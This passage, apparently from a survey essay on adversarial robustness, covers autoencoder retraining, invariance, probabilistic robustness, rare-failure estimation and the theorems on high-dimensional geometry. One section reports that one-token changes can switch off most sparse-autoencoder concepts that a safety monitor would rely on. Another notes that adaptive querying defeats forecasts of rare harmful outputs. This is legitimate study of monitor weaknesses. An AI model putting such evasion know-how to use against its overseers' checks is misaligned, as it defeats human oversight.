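| MNIST, sparse | 0.00561 | 0.00243 | 0.00280 |
| MNIST, dense | 0.00258 | 0.00228 | 0.00238 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.00294 | 0.00256 | 0.00301 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.04785 | 0.04581 | 0.05544 |
| SVHN, sparse | 0.00887 | 0.00235 | 0.00293 |
| SVHN, dense | 0.00659 | 0.00421 | 0.00858 |
| SVHN, convolutional | 0.00128 | 0.00095 | 0.00098 |
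| SVHN, adversarial | 0.00173 | 0.00129 | 0.00130 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.00669 | 0.00562 | 0.00564 |

(A sparse autoencoder has a training penalty that keeps most of its latent values at or near zero. The "adversarial" autoencoder takes its name from its training method and has nothing to do with adversarial examples.)

The images found by search reduced the error in every row, including by 56.7% for the sparse autoencoder on MNIST and 73.5% for the one on SVHN. But noisy copies achieved 88% of the MNIST reduction and 91% of the SVHN reduction. Their noise had a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record, so they were practically duplicates.

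Extra training is a more likely explanation for most of the improvement. The original sparse autoencoder on MNIST went through its training images 50 times, while the retrained versions went through a set twice as large 80 times. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the searched images help the model generalise. The original model already generalised well, with an error of 0.00563 on its training images and 0.00561 on test images, but it hadn't learned to reconstruct either set very accurately.

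Extra training can't explain all the results. For three autoencoders in the table (the convolutional and adversarial ones on MNIST and the dense one on SVHN), training on noisy copies increased the error, while training on images found by the search reduced it after the same number of passes. The search evidently produced useful training data in those cases, but useful training data need not consist of inputs the model gets wrong. Developers often add rotated or mirrored photographs to a training set without concluding that the model was wrong about each of them.

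Retraining SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with searched images raised the accuracy of a classifier built on the encoder from 91.30% to 92.88%. Hsu and colleagues didn't report a comparison with noisy copies for this experiment. The retrained encoder was also harder to attack with PGD, so training on large changes made it less sensitive to small ones.

The method failed on Coil-20, a set of 1,440 photographs of 20 objects. The test error of an autoencoder that selects the most informative pixels nearly doubled, from 0.00693 to 0.01374. The accuracy of a classifier using those pixels fell from 98.96% to 96.88%, a difference of six of the 288 test images. Hsu and colleagues blame the pixel-selection method and the model's limited capacity. The search had succeeded on only 9.21% of the training images, so over 90% of the added images were exact copies. Copies alone should hardly change what a model learns,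 which suggests that retraining can change the error substantially for reasons unrelated to adversarial examples.

A more direct test would be to repeat the search on the retrained model and check whether very different images had become harder to find. Hsu and colleagues ran a second round for the sparse autoencoder on SVHN, and its error fell further, to 0.00199, but they did not report how different the second set of images was.

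### When insensitivity is a fault

Kos and colleagues' MNIST model compresses 784 pixel values into 50 numbers. No continuous function can do this without giving some different images the same representation, so some insensitivity is unavoidable. Insensitivity can also be deliberate. SimCLR, for example, trains its encoder to produce similar representations for different crops of the same photograph. Whether insensitivity is a fault therefore depends on which differences the model should preserve.

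*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defines excessive invariance as "excessive insensitivity to semantically meaningful transformations", and points out that one image can reveal both this failure and oversensitivity to small changes. Suppose an attacker makes a small change to an image of a 3 that gives it the same representation as an 8. The representation has moved too far from that of the original 3, and two images with different meanings now share one representation. Kos and colleagues' latent attack produces this kind of image.

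*Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) proposes the more mechanical rule that an encoder should be insensitive to a transformation only if the transformation doesn't make distinct data points collide. Turning a photograph of a cat upside down is harmless by this rule, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. To measure near-collisions, the paper counts how often a transformed image's nearest unaltered neighbour in the latent space belongs to a different class. Labels are therefore still needed, at least for testing.

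Another option is to ask people whether the inputs a network treats alike really are alike. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) studied "model metamers", inputs that produce the same activity as a natural image at a chosen layer of a network but have different content. According to the summary in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), metamers from the later layers were often unrecognisable to people, whether or not the network was trained with labels. This is better evidence of a fault than meeting Hsu and colleagues' condition, because people have confirmed that the network treats unlike things alike. The noise images that CLIP matches to "a photo of a bedroom" point to a similar fault.

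Reducing one kind of failure doesn't necessarily reduce the other. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), Tausani, Muratore and colleagues ran both searches on image classifiers trained with labels. To test insensitivity, they looked for images that differed as much as possible from a reference image, either in their pixels or in a middle or late layer of the network, without changing the response of one of the network's output units. They then tested how well 25 people and several other networks could identify these images. When the search varied the pixels, images from an adversarially trained network were easier to recognise than those from an ordinary one, but this advantage shrank when the search varied the deeper layers. Adversarial training had made the network less sensitive to small changes in pixels without making its insensitivity at higher levels more human-like.

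### Concepts inside language models

Researchers now use sparse autoencoders to study large language models. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents them internally as lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites such a list as a much longer one in which most entries are zero. Ideally, each non-zero entry stands for a concept a person can recognise, such as sport or a request for something harmful.

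Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, state both definitions of failure side by side:

$$\max_{x'}\, d_z(z,z')\ \text{ subject to }\ d_x(x,x')\le\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \min_{x_2}\, d_z(z,z_2)\ \text{ subject to }\ d_x(x,x_2)\ge\delta$$

Here d_x is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, and d_z is the share of active concepts that two texts don't have in common. The left formula describes excessive sensitivity, and the right one describes excessive insensitivity. To look for insensitivity in practice, Li and colleagues changed one token of x so that its concepts matched those of an unrelated text as closely as possible.

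In tests on a version of Google's Gemma 2 model, a well-chosen change to one token left only 20% to 30% of the original concepts active. Another change nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated text, but the two texts in each pair had started with less than 30% of their concepts in common, so they usually remained easy to tell apart. The evidence for excessive sensitivity is therefore stronger.

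The sparse autoencoder seems to be more fragile than the language model it describes. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the language model's internal activations to detect broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful. The attacks raised these classifiers' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. A safety monitor that relied on the autoencoder's individual concepts would do much worse, because an attacker could switch off about 90% of the concepts that Li and colleagues selected.

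Some of the changes may be correct, though. Li and colleagues assume that texts a few tokens apart have similar meanings, but replacing "safe" with "unsafe" reverses the meaning of a sentence, so its concepts should change. The classifiers might miss this because they detect only broad properties. A further experiment largely avoids the problem by having another language model replace one word in each text with a synonym that wasn't chosen to cause a failure. On average, only 66% to 73% of the original concepts remained active, so the autoencoder's description of a text can change substantially even when its meaning hardly does.

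## Estimating failure by random sampling

Some changes to an input are accidental, such as the noise a camera adds to a photograph. If a system faces only accidental changes, how often a harmful one will occur matters more to its developers than whether one exists. Several researchers have therefore proposed measures that use random changes and lie between average accuracy and the worst case.

### The probability that a random change causes an error

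Let p(x′|x) be a probability distribution over changed versions of an input x. It might, for example, give every image within the budget the same chance. The probability that a random change makes the classifier f wrong about x is

$$F(x,y) = \Pr_{x'\sim p(\cdot|x)}\big[f(x')\neq y\big]$$

Wang and colleagues average this probability over all inputs, while Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, count the inputs for which it exceeds a tolerance ρ:

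$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[F(x,y)\big] \qquad\qquad \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[F(x,y)>\rho\big]$$

When ρ is 0.01, an input passes if at least 99% of random changes leave the answer correct. Suppose that six of ten images have no failures within the budget, three fail under one in a million changes, and one fails under half of all changes. Average accuracy under random change is 95%, nine of the ten images pass, and robust accuracy is 60%.

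Wang and colleagues give a medical example of why the difference matters. One network withstands every attack on 80% of scans, but random scanner noise often makes it misclassify the other 20%. A second network withstands attacks on far fewer scans but is correct under 95% of random changes overall. If noise causes the first network to misclassify those 20% of scans half the time, it misdiagnoses 10% of patients, twice as many as the second. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies this kind of measure to medical classifiers.

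Robey and colleagues tested several training methods on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Their own method draws random changes to each training image and lowers the average loss over the worst of them.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under random change | Images robust to 99% of changes | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
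| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Robey and colleagues | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The network in the last row is robust to almost all random changes on most images, yet an attacker can make it fail on nearly every image. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 92.9% on clean images, 89.4% under random changes of about 8/255 and 0.0% under attack. When the random changes were about three times larger, its accuracy fell to 57.6%, while a network trained on such noise was 89.9% accurate and an adversarially trained one was 86.1% accurate.

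These figures suggest that training on random changes protects better against noise. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 models in *PRBench* and concluded that adversarial training usually improves robustness to random changes more than methods designed for that purpose, while those methods do little against attacks. Part of the disagreement may come from how one treats errors on clean images. In the table, the adversarially trained network has fewer images that are robust to 99% of changes than Robey and colleagues' network, because it classifies fewer clean images correctly. But those images amount to 97.6% of its clean accuracy, compared with 94.4% for Robey and colleagues' network.

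### How many trials a rare failure takes

If a fraction p of random changes causes an error, the chance of finding at least one error in n independent trials is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

When one change in a million fails, 10,000 trials find a failure only about 1% of the time. A tester who sees no failures can still put an upper limit on the rate. The 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean run of n trials would have a 5% chance:

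$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 700,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.3 in a million. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Measuring a rate of one in a million to within about 10%, rather than just bounding it, would take about 100 million trials. These numbers are for a single image.

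Wang and colleagues point out that estimating the average failure rate over a whole test set takes much less computation, and often needs only one random change per image. A few fragile images dominate that average, so a sturdy image's failure rate barely affects it, whether that rate is one in a thousand or one in a billion. The average therefore gives almost no information about rare failures on the sturdy images.

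*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) proposes multi-level splitting, which estimates the rate of rare failures with fewer samples. The tester scores each changed image by how close the network came to an error, keeps the worst tenth, and generates new random changes near those, rejecting any that are further from an error than the cutoff for that tenth. The tester repeats these steps until they reach actual errors. If that takes six rounds, the estimated failure rate is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. Each round uses thousands of images, while plain random sampling would need many millions in total.

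Another method, importance sampling, draws from a second distribution q that produces failures more often, then corrects for the bias:

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x'_i|x)}{q(x'_i|x)}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_i)\neq y\big]$$

A failure that q produces 1,000 times too often gets a weight of 1/1,000. Both methods steer sampling towards failures much as an attack does, but they account for how unlikely each step was, so the result is still a probability.

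### Random noise against gradient attacks

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, asked whether a successful attack on an image indicates that random noise of the same size is likely to cause an error. The first experiment tested the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Rossolini drew up to 700,000 random perturbations per image and counted the image as misclassified if even one caused an error. Gradient attacks still caused errors on substantially more images, and random search came close only at large budgets.

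Rossolini then measured what happens between pure noise and the attack. Let v be the direction of the attack's change, scaled to length 1. Each trial adds

$$\eta = \Pi(\xi), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(\kappa v, I)$$

to the image. Here ξ is Gaussian noise with a push of size κ in the direction of the attack, and Π rescales the result to the size of the attack's change. When the concentration parameter κ is zero, the change is ordinary noise. As κ grows, the change becomes more and more like the attack itself. The share of these changes that cause an error is the "directional perturbation risk".

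As a reference point, Rossolini set κ to the fourth root of the number of values in an image, which is about 19 for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet images, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 256 noisy trials per image:

| Attack | Attack success rate | Errors under biased noise (κ ≈ 19) | κ needed for 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
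| PGD, 5 steps | 100% | 3.6% | 135 |
| PGN | 100% | 8.0% | 52 |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 11.8% | 37 |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| Directional noisy attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

(MI-FGSM repeats FGSM and carries momentum from one step to the next. PGN also adds noise and favours regions where the loss is flat.)

Twenty-step PGD succeeded on essentially every image, but noise biased towards its direction caused an error only about 3% of the time. FGSM failed on 9% of the images, but noise biased towards the directions it found caused errors more than four times as often. Rossolini designed the directional noisy attack to look for directions in which noise is more likely to cause errors. At each step, the attack averages the gradient over ten noisy copies of the image, so it favours broad regions of failure over narrow ones.

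Other networks gave similar results at the same budget:

| Network and images | PGD success, 20 steps | Errors, noise biased towards PGD | Errors, noise biased towards FGSM | Errors, noise biased towards directional noisy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 100% | 3.6% | 18.6% | 23.4% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 100% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| WideResNet-101, ImageNet | 99.9% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
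| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 3.2% | 10% | 13% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 1.8% | 6.4% | 7.7% |

(For CIFAR-10, the last column gives the best of four settings of Rossolini's attack.)

The 3% figure isn't an estimate of how often sensor noise would fool ResNet-50, and the true rate is probably lower. Rossolini describes the reference value of κ as statistically close to uniform noise because broadly the same images are most at risk at that value as under unbiased noise. But this compares how the images rank, not how often they fail. With 150,528 values per image, the push is almost 20 times the typical alignment between unbiased noise and any given direction, and unbiased noise would align that well less than once in 10⁸⁰ draws.

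The L-infinity comparison also favours the attacks, because Rossolini rescales each noise pattern until its largest entry equals the budget. A typical entry is then only about a fifth of the budget, whereas FGSM changes every value by the full budget. In L2, where the noise and the attack have the same length, the gap is smaller but still large. At a budget of 2, twenty-step PGD again succeeded on every image, and noise biased towards the PGD attack caused errors 6.9% of the time.

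Rossolini also found that when κ was low, the network already had low confidence on most of the images with high failure rates. Confidence may therefore help identify images vulnerable to random noise, though it is a poor guide to which images are vulnerable to an attacker.

### Choosing the random changes

A failure probability depends on the distribution of changes, and testers rarely know the right one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, showed how much this can matter for CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 network classified correctly. With changes of up to 8/255, the network was still correct 99.30% of the time under uniform noise, but on only 6.33% of the images under a ten-step PGD attack. They then trained a small model to produce the noise distribution that would cause the most errors.

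When the noise could differ from class to class, the network was right 86.51% of the time. Its error rate was about 19 times as high as under uniform noise, even though the noise was not tailored to individual images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues present their measure as a conservative estimate for testers who don't know the real noise distribution.

The measure is conservative only if the search finds the worst noise distribution, and here it evidently didn't. In theory, noise that can adapt to each image should reduce accuracy at least as much as noise with a single distribution for all images. In the experiment, the network was right 95.01% of the time under the adaptive noise and 91.10% under the single distribution. These figures are therefore upper limits on robustness, like the results of any attack. Deciding which distributions to allow is also difficult. If they include one that always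 makes the same chosen change to a given image, the worst distribution is the best attack, and the measure becomes robust accuracy.

Another approach is to test changes that cameras and weather produce. Hendrycks and Dietterich did this in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The tester measures accuracy on each kind and averages the results. The images can look much worse than adversarial ones, but this is still an average-case measure because the tester doesn't search for the corruption that would most harm a particular network.

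The average accuracy across kinds of corruption can hide a serious weakness to one of them. A network that is 80% accurate on 14 kinds of corruption and 20% accurate on fog still averages 76%. Croce and colleagues found such a weakness to fog in adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. The average also gives every kind of corruption the same weight, although a car in a foggy port city drives through far more fog than snow. To turn corruption results into a failure rate, a developer has to estimate how often each condition occurs where the system will be used.

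### Who chooses the inputs

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary for models in benign environments. Safety engineers normally ask whether a failure rate is low enough. For a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, for example, they use the probability that the system fails when it is needed. An attack success rate of 100% can't tell them that probability. Rossolini likewise calls it "generally unjustified" to use an attack's success to infer the risk posed by random noise, but recommends using both kinds of test.

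*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives two reasons for studying the worst case anyway. If a model is robust in the worst case, no attack within the threat model can break it. The worst case is also a property of the network itself and does not depend on how good any particular attack is.

Another argument is that inputs often stop being random once people act on a model's outputs. Suppose a company buys houses at prices set by a learned predictor, which overvalues half of all houses by $10,000 and undervalues the other half by the same amount. Across randomly chosen houses, the errors cancel out on average. But if owners know what their houses are worth, only those with overvalued houses will sell, and the company loses $10,000 on every purchase. The sellers cause this loss just by choosing whether to sell, without altering an input or attacking the predictor.

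An optimiser can have the same effect without an opponent. Suppose an engineer uses a model to score a million random designs for a part, then builds the highest-scoring one. If the model wildly overrates one design in a million, the batch has a 63% chance of containing at least one such design, in which case the engineer will probably build it. A test on 10,000 random designs would almost certainly have missed the problem.

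The critics are right about sensor noise, which isn't chosen to exploit a network's weaknesses. But a failure rate measured on random inputs can be misleading if an attacker chooses even a few of the inputs the system receives. If random inputs fail once in a million and one input in 10,000 comes from an attacker who always succeeds, the overall failure rate is about 101 in a million, and the attacker causes 99% of the failures. For a system open to the public, I would want a good reason to believe there are no attackers before relying on the random-input rate alone.

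### Rarity and the effort of finding a failure

Failures can become much rarer in random samples while becoming only slightly harder to find on purpose. Suppose a classifier fails only when 20 independent features of an image, each as likely to be on as off, all have particular settings. A random image meets this condition with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. An attacker who can see whether each change brings the classifier closer to an error can set the features correctly one at a time, in about 20 trials. If a developer adds ten more features to the condition, random failures become about a thousand times rarer, at one in 1.07 billion, but the attacker needs only about ten more trials.

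In general, the expected number of random trials is 1/p, whereas the number of yes-or-no choices needed to specify a failure is

$$\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

Real features interact, so real attacks don't follow this formula exactly, but it helps explain how twenty steps of PGD can find failures that 700,000 random perturbations miss. The attacker's advantage depends on being able to measure partial progress, which masked gradients prevent. Without that ability, the attacker in the example would have to guess about a million times.

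Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random draws, can help when the danger really does come from the number of random inputs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) names extrapolation, along with importance sampling, as one of the usual ways to estimate rare risks. If each input x has a risk Q(x), the chance that the worst of n independent inputs exceeds a threshold τ is

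$$1-\Pr\big[Q(x)\le\tau\big]^n$$

as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sets out. The difficulty is that the riskiest inputs may not appear in a small test at all.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest inputs that do appear. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so they measure the probability p that a query produces a harmful answer, even if it hasn't yet done so. They convert p to a score ψ and assume that, among the riskiest queries, the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries n:

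$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p), \qquad \ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here ψₙ is the score that one query in n exceeds, and a and b come from fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. The line then predicts about 0.6% for the riskiest in 10,000 and about 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

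Jones and colleagues tried this on queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest was too low 72% of the time.

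The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the people sending them don't adapt to the model's answers. Someone who rewrites each query after seeing the last answer breaks both assumptions, and may get a harmful answer much sooner than the forecast for 90,000 random queries suggests.

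## Mathematical results on average and worst-case error

Attacks and random tests check one input at a time, so they can miss failures on untried inputs, while a proof can cover every input at once. Researchers have proved general theorems about how close errors must be to ordinary inputs, given a classifier's average error. They have also developed certificates, which guarantee that one model's prediction stays the same for all inputs within a certain distance of a particular input.

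### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose each of the n numbers in an input is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A classifier is wrong whenever the first number is above 2.33 and right otherwise. Its errors fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. This bell curve has 1% of its area above 2.33, so the error rate is 1%.

The first number of a typical input is near 0, so adding about 2.33 to it produces an error. This distance doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, n, but a typical input's distance from the centre of the distribution is about √n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, that is about 55.

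No other arrangement of the errors would keep them further away. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, says that if a set of errors has probability μ, the share of inputs within a distance ε of an error is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\varepsilon\big)$$

Here Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve below t, and a half-space gives exactly this value. At a 1% error rate, half of all inputs are within 2.33 of an error and 99% are within 4.65. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, meaning that in many high-dimensional distributions, any set with non-negligible probability is close to almost every point.

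Reducing the error rate increases the distance to the nearest error only slowly. Cutting the rate 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, roughly doubles the distance, and half of all inputs are still within 4.75 of an error.

Photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, but the noise experimenters add to them often does. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) therefore applied the theorem to noisy copies of a single photograph. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network misclassifies a fraction μ of the copies, at least half of the copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With σ = 0.1 and 1% errors, that distance is 0.23, whereas the noise has a length of about 5.5 on CIFAR-10. To keep most copies at least 0.5 from any error at this noise level, the network would have to misclassify fewer than three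 in ten million.

For the original photograph, the same formula gives the distance to the nearest error if the boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues found that PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks usually found errors at close to this distance. One network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. The attack also found an "indri" error at 0.024, which the rate of "miniature poodle" errors had not revealed.

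### Spheres and strings of bits

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task in which every input has a known right answer. Points lie on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a classifier must identify which sphere each point is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. But when the researchers ran PGD along the surface of the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

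Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any classifier with error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to an error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

At an error rate of one in ten million, this gives 0.23. The result holds for any classifier that makes some errors, whatever its design, as long as the data cover the sphere evenly. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to the limit.

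A simpler network shows how such rare errors can arise. It squares 500 rotated coordinates, multiplies each square by a learned coefficient and compares the sum with 1. The network is perfect only if every coefficient lies between about 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random points, and its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, yet 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside that range. The effects of the wrong coefficients average out on a random point, but an attacker can move the point towards a direction where one of them has a large effect on the sum.

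In another run, the researchers started from a network with no errors and continued training it. The average loss, which training was meant to reduce, kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps an attack could find errors again.

The theorem doesn't rule out robustness on this task. With unlimited training data, the simpler network learned all 500 coefficients correctly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that gives a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, so the method can use the distances between points to identify which sphere they are on.

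Diochnos and colleagues proved a similar result for strings of n bits in which every string is equally likely. The number of ones in a random string has a standard deviation of √n/2. The errors are hardest to reach if they are all the strings with the most ones, and at a 1% error rate these start 2.33 standard deviations above the average. A typical string is therefore about

$$2.33 \times \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2} \approx 1.17\sqrt{n}$$

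flips away. For strings of 10,000 bits, about 117 flips raise the risk from 1% to 50%, and about 234 raise it to 99%. Diochnos and colleagues use the error-region definition here, so none of these failures comes from crossing the true boundary.

### Why random noise misses nearby errors

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove that a classifier can be accurate and withstand random noise while almost every input has an error close by. In their simplest model, each of two classes lies inside a ball of radius 1, and the centres are a distance 2a apart. The inputs may be denser in some places, but never more than A times as dense as an even spread. The classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between the centres. For changes measured in L2, they prove three limits:

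$$\text{error rate} \le \tfrac{A}{2}\,(1-a^2)^{n/2}$$

$$\text{share of inputs safe from every change of length } \delta \;\le\; \tfrac{A}{2}\,\big(1-(\delta-a)^2\big)^{n/2}$$

$$\text{share of random changes up to length } \delta \text{ that cause an error} \;\le\; A\Big(1-\big(\tfrac{a}{1+\delta}\big)^2\Big)^{n/2}$$

With a = 0.1, an even spread and 3,072 dimensions, the error rate is below one in ten million, even though the balls overlap heavily. Some change of length 0.2 causes an error for all but fewer than one in ten million inputs, but a random change of up to that length causes an error at most about once in 44,000 trials. Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so almost every input is about 0.1 from the boundary. Random changes rarely cross the boundary because they are almost at right angles to the one direction that leads across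 it.

Sutton and colleagues extend these results to other distributions and to gently curved boundaries. They also trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and a gradient attack fooled these networks on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. Random changes up to five times as large as the attack's caused at least one error on only 2.6% of those images, while changes up to ten times as large did so on 41%.

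That last figure is far higher than the flat-boundary model allows. At ten times the distance to a flat boundary, each trial would have at most a one in ten million chance of finding an error, so 2,000 trials should succeed on at most about 0.02% of images. Either the real boundaries curve around the images or the attack missed much closer errors. The theory explains why random noise rarely finds failures, but it doesn't accurately predict how often it finds them.

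### Whether real images fit the theorems

Diochnos and colleagues point out that their result, like the other limits proven at the time, doesn't cover images. Gilmer and colleagues found an early sign that images behave differently. They constructed a set of errors, a half-space, that contains 1% of MNIST digits but is 6.59 away from a digit on average. An ordinary network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, had errors only 1.3 away on average. Handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors far out along one of those directions can be far from most digits.

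Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general way to measure this. They search for a region that contains a fixed share of the images and has as few other images as possible within the perturbation budget. If a classifier were wrong only inside that region, its clean error would be the share of images inside, and its adversarial risk would be the share inside or within the budget. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, improved the search by using half-spaces. These are the results for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

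| Search | Images inside the region | Images inside or within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| Prescott and colleagues | 5.22% | 6.28% |

A classifier with about 5% clean error could in principle have a robust accuracy of nearly 94%. Concentration of measure makes a loss of only about one percentage point to attacks unavoidable, while real networks lose 20 points or more. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure isn't the main cause of adversarial examples in these images.

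However, it may be impossible to train a classifier whose errors all fall in such a region. Zhang and Evans (2021) showed in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that real networks tend to fail on ambiguous photographs, using a version of the CIFAR-10 test set that several people had labelled. They repeated the search but accepted only regions whose labels were about as uncertain as those of the images that good networks get wrong. For a classifier with at least 8% clean error, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%. The true limit could be higher than 82%, because a better search might find a region with fewer images nearby.

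Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. For an input to be classified robustly, its distance from the edge of the region the classifier assigns to its class must be at least the budget. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is near its edge. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, moving the edge inwards by 0.01 leaves about four parts in 100 trillion of the volume. So a useful robust classifier generally requires at least one class to be packed into a tiny part of the input space. Pal and colleagues also prove that a useful robust classifier exists when the classes are packed into small regions that are far enough apart, though the proof gives no general method for training one.

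Photographs may well meet this condition, since Salvatore and colleagues found only 10 to 20 dimensions of variation within a CIFAR-10 class. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats the theorems about spheres as a warning about high-dimensional geometry, and says they probably don't explain practical adversarial examples on their own.

### Whether robustness needs more data

Even if a robust classifier exists, the training data may not be enough to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes with Gaussian noise. Each class has an average input, and the two averages are mirror images. In d dimensions, the averages have length √d, and the noise has a standard deviation proportional to d to the power 1/4. One labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy if the noise isn't too strong. For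 99% robust accuracy at a fixed L-infinity budget ε, the necessary number of examples is between

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \quad\text{and}\quad c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where c and c′ are constants. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm.

Extra data reduces the noise in a classifier's weights, as a worked example shows. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, every value in the class averages is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A learner uses one training example as the weights of a linear classifier. The right class's typical score is 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. But its weights are mostly noise, and each noisy weight gives an attacker another way to lower the score. By changing every input value by 0.25, a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation, the attacker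 lowers the score by about 10,200 and reduces accuracy to slightly below half. If the learner averages ten examples, much of the noise in the weights cancels. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 3,800 and almost never succeeds.

Schmidt and colleagues also describe a case where the extra data isn't necessary. If every value in the input is exactly +1 or −1, a classifier can first round each value to the nearer of the two. This undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for robust accuracy. A purely linear classifier can't round and still needs many more examples. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to a network made it much more robust on them. Whether robust accuracy requires extra data therefore depends on the kind of data and on what the designer knows about it.

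Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, until it classified almost all attacked training images correctly. On test images, its accuracy was 87% without attacks but only 47% with them, so most of the failure to generalise concerned robustness. Wu and colleagues later made large gains by using artificial training images. This is consistent with a shortage of data, but it doesn't show that the shortage follows the Gaussian formula.

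### Whether robustness conflicts with accuracy

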